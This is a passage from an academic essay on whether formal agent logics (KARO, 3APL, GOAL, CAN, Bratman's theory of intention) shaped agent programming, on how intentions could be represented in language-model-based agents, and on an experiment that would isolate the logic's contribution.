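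Rao and Georgeff also describe a system that simulated air combat. They report that after engineers replaced its FORTRAN rules for pilots' reasoning with plans, changing the pilots' tactics took less than a day instead of two months. This is good evidence for writing such knowledge as plans in a high-level language, but it provides very little evidence about the logic, because engineers can write such plans without any axiom about intention.

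Dignum and Sonenberg gave a different example of influence in their 2004 exchange with Edmonds, the development from the logic KARO to the language 3APL. KARO stands for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. Van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer present it in *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents* as a way to specify what agents know and can do. For example, when the pool is closed, Anna still has the ability to swim but not the opportunity.

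Rather little of this carried over into the first version of 3APL in 1999. Its goals were procedures, much like AgentSpeak's intentions. Its closest equivalent to an ability was perhaps a "capability", which Dennis and colleagues describe as an internal action that changes the agent's beliefs. Van Eijk, Hindriks and colleagues (2001) returned to the connection in *On programming KARO agents*. Hindriks and Meyer (2007) were still working on how to ground KARO in a programming language in *Agent Logics as Program Logics*. If KARO had supplied 3APL's rules from the beginning, these researchers would have had much less left to connect. Later versions of 3APL did adopt declarative goals, about five years after the first.

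GOAL and CAN draw more on the logics. De Boer and colleagues, some from the KARO work and some from 3APL, call the commitment strategy one of the main insights of agent logic, and built it into GOAL. Winikoff and colleagues took the requirements for goals in CAN from earlier formal work, including Rao and Georgeff's. A goal should be persistent, unachieved, possible and consistent with other goals, and the agent should know it has the goal. Herzig and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they say that neither agent logic nor agent programming influenced the other.

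However, the designers mainly took a short list of requirements and left out the possible worlds. They could have found much of the list in Bratman. In Meyer and colleagues' summary of his theory, an agent abandons an intention only if the agent has achieved it, believes it impossible, or has abandoned a larger intention that it served.

### Intentions in agents built on language models

It is less obvious what would count as an intention in an agent built around a language model. Suppose Anna's booking program is now a language model connected to a booking site, and it outputs the message "I will look for cheaper seats at six o'clock." No search will happen unless something starts the model again at six, even though the message sounds like an intention.

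*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines replies like this one, which rely on something the agent lacks. Other researchers test whether an agent later acts on an intention, which assumes that the agent will still be running then. The paper investigates whether it will be, and whether the model knows what its setup allows it to do. This also matters for Cohen and Levesque's definition, because it is hard to see what could persist in a system that keeps no record after it replies.

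*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) places the intention in the software around the model, as a structured plan, a queue of calls to other programs, or a workflow. A plan the model drafts becomes an intention only when that software adopts it, for example after a feasibility check or a person's approval. On this account, Anna's program would intend to look at six only if its software had scheduled the search.

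Others store more about each intention. In *Proactive AI* (2026), a conversational agent records the messages it plans to send and the occasions for reconsidering them, with rules for what happens when something new occurs. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an intention as a structure with a target or a condition to maintain, a priority, and conditions for keeping and ending it. This definition covers maintenance and also something like suspension, since an intention can be dormant while the agent remains committed to it.

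*Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) treats intentions as shared objects that several agents can register, monitor and retire. Ferrario and Oltramari's ontology would not allow this, because it makes the object of an intention private to one agent.

Language models can also replace parts of the older cycle. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, a system whose beliefs and plans are in ordinary language. NatBDI uses a model to test whether a plan's precondition follows from the agent's beliefs, and treats it as satisfied if it does. Beliefs no longer have to be simple facts, but the programmer can't work out from exact rules which plans will apply.

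*Contemporary Agent Technology* also asks whether a language model can have beliefs or desires, or can only simulate them. An engineer can check whether the program made its six o'clock search without answering this question. But a stored record is an intention in Bratman's sense only if it controls what the agent does. One could test this by deleting or changing the record and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the model searches for cheaper seats anyway, the record only described what it was going to do.

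### A comparison that would isolate the logic

To find out whether a logic improves programs, researchers have to test it separately from the ideas it expresses. Nobody did this for Timeful, and the FORTRAN comparison changed both the language and the way engineers wrote down pilots' knowledge.

A fairer comparison would give the booking problem to three groups of programming teams, all using the same language. The first group would get only the task. The second would also get the requirements in plain English, such as that an agent should drop a goal once it believes it has achieved it. The third would get the task, the same requirements in both plain English and an exact logical form, and a tool for checking programs against the logic. Each group would need several teams, because programmers differ a great deal.

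The researchers would then run every program in situations the teams hadn't seen, including presents, cancellations, rumours and a booking site that stays down. They would count second tickets, missed journeys, endless retries and the hours each team spent. If the second group did better than the first, the concepts would have helped. There would be evidence for the logic only if the third group did better than the second.

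De Boer and colleagues' work suggests how the third group might gain an advantage. They give a proof system for GOAL and use it to prove an example program correct, whereas testing can't cover every possible situation. But they don't compare the proof with what a careful programmer would have found by testing, so the size of the advantage is still unknown.

Testing the idea of commitment would require a different experiment. One could use recorded radar data to compare the delays and computing time of the OASIS agent with those of an agent that recalculates the landing sequence whenever the wind changes. If OASIS, the committed agent, did better, this would support Bratman's claim that agents benefit from not constantly reconsidering their plans, but it would not show that building the agent required a possible-worlds logic.
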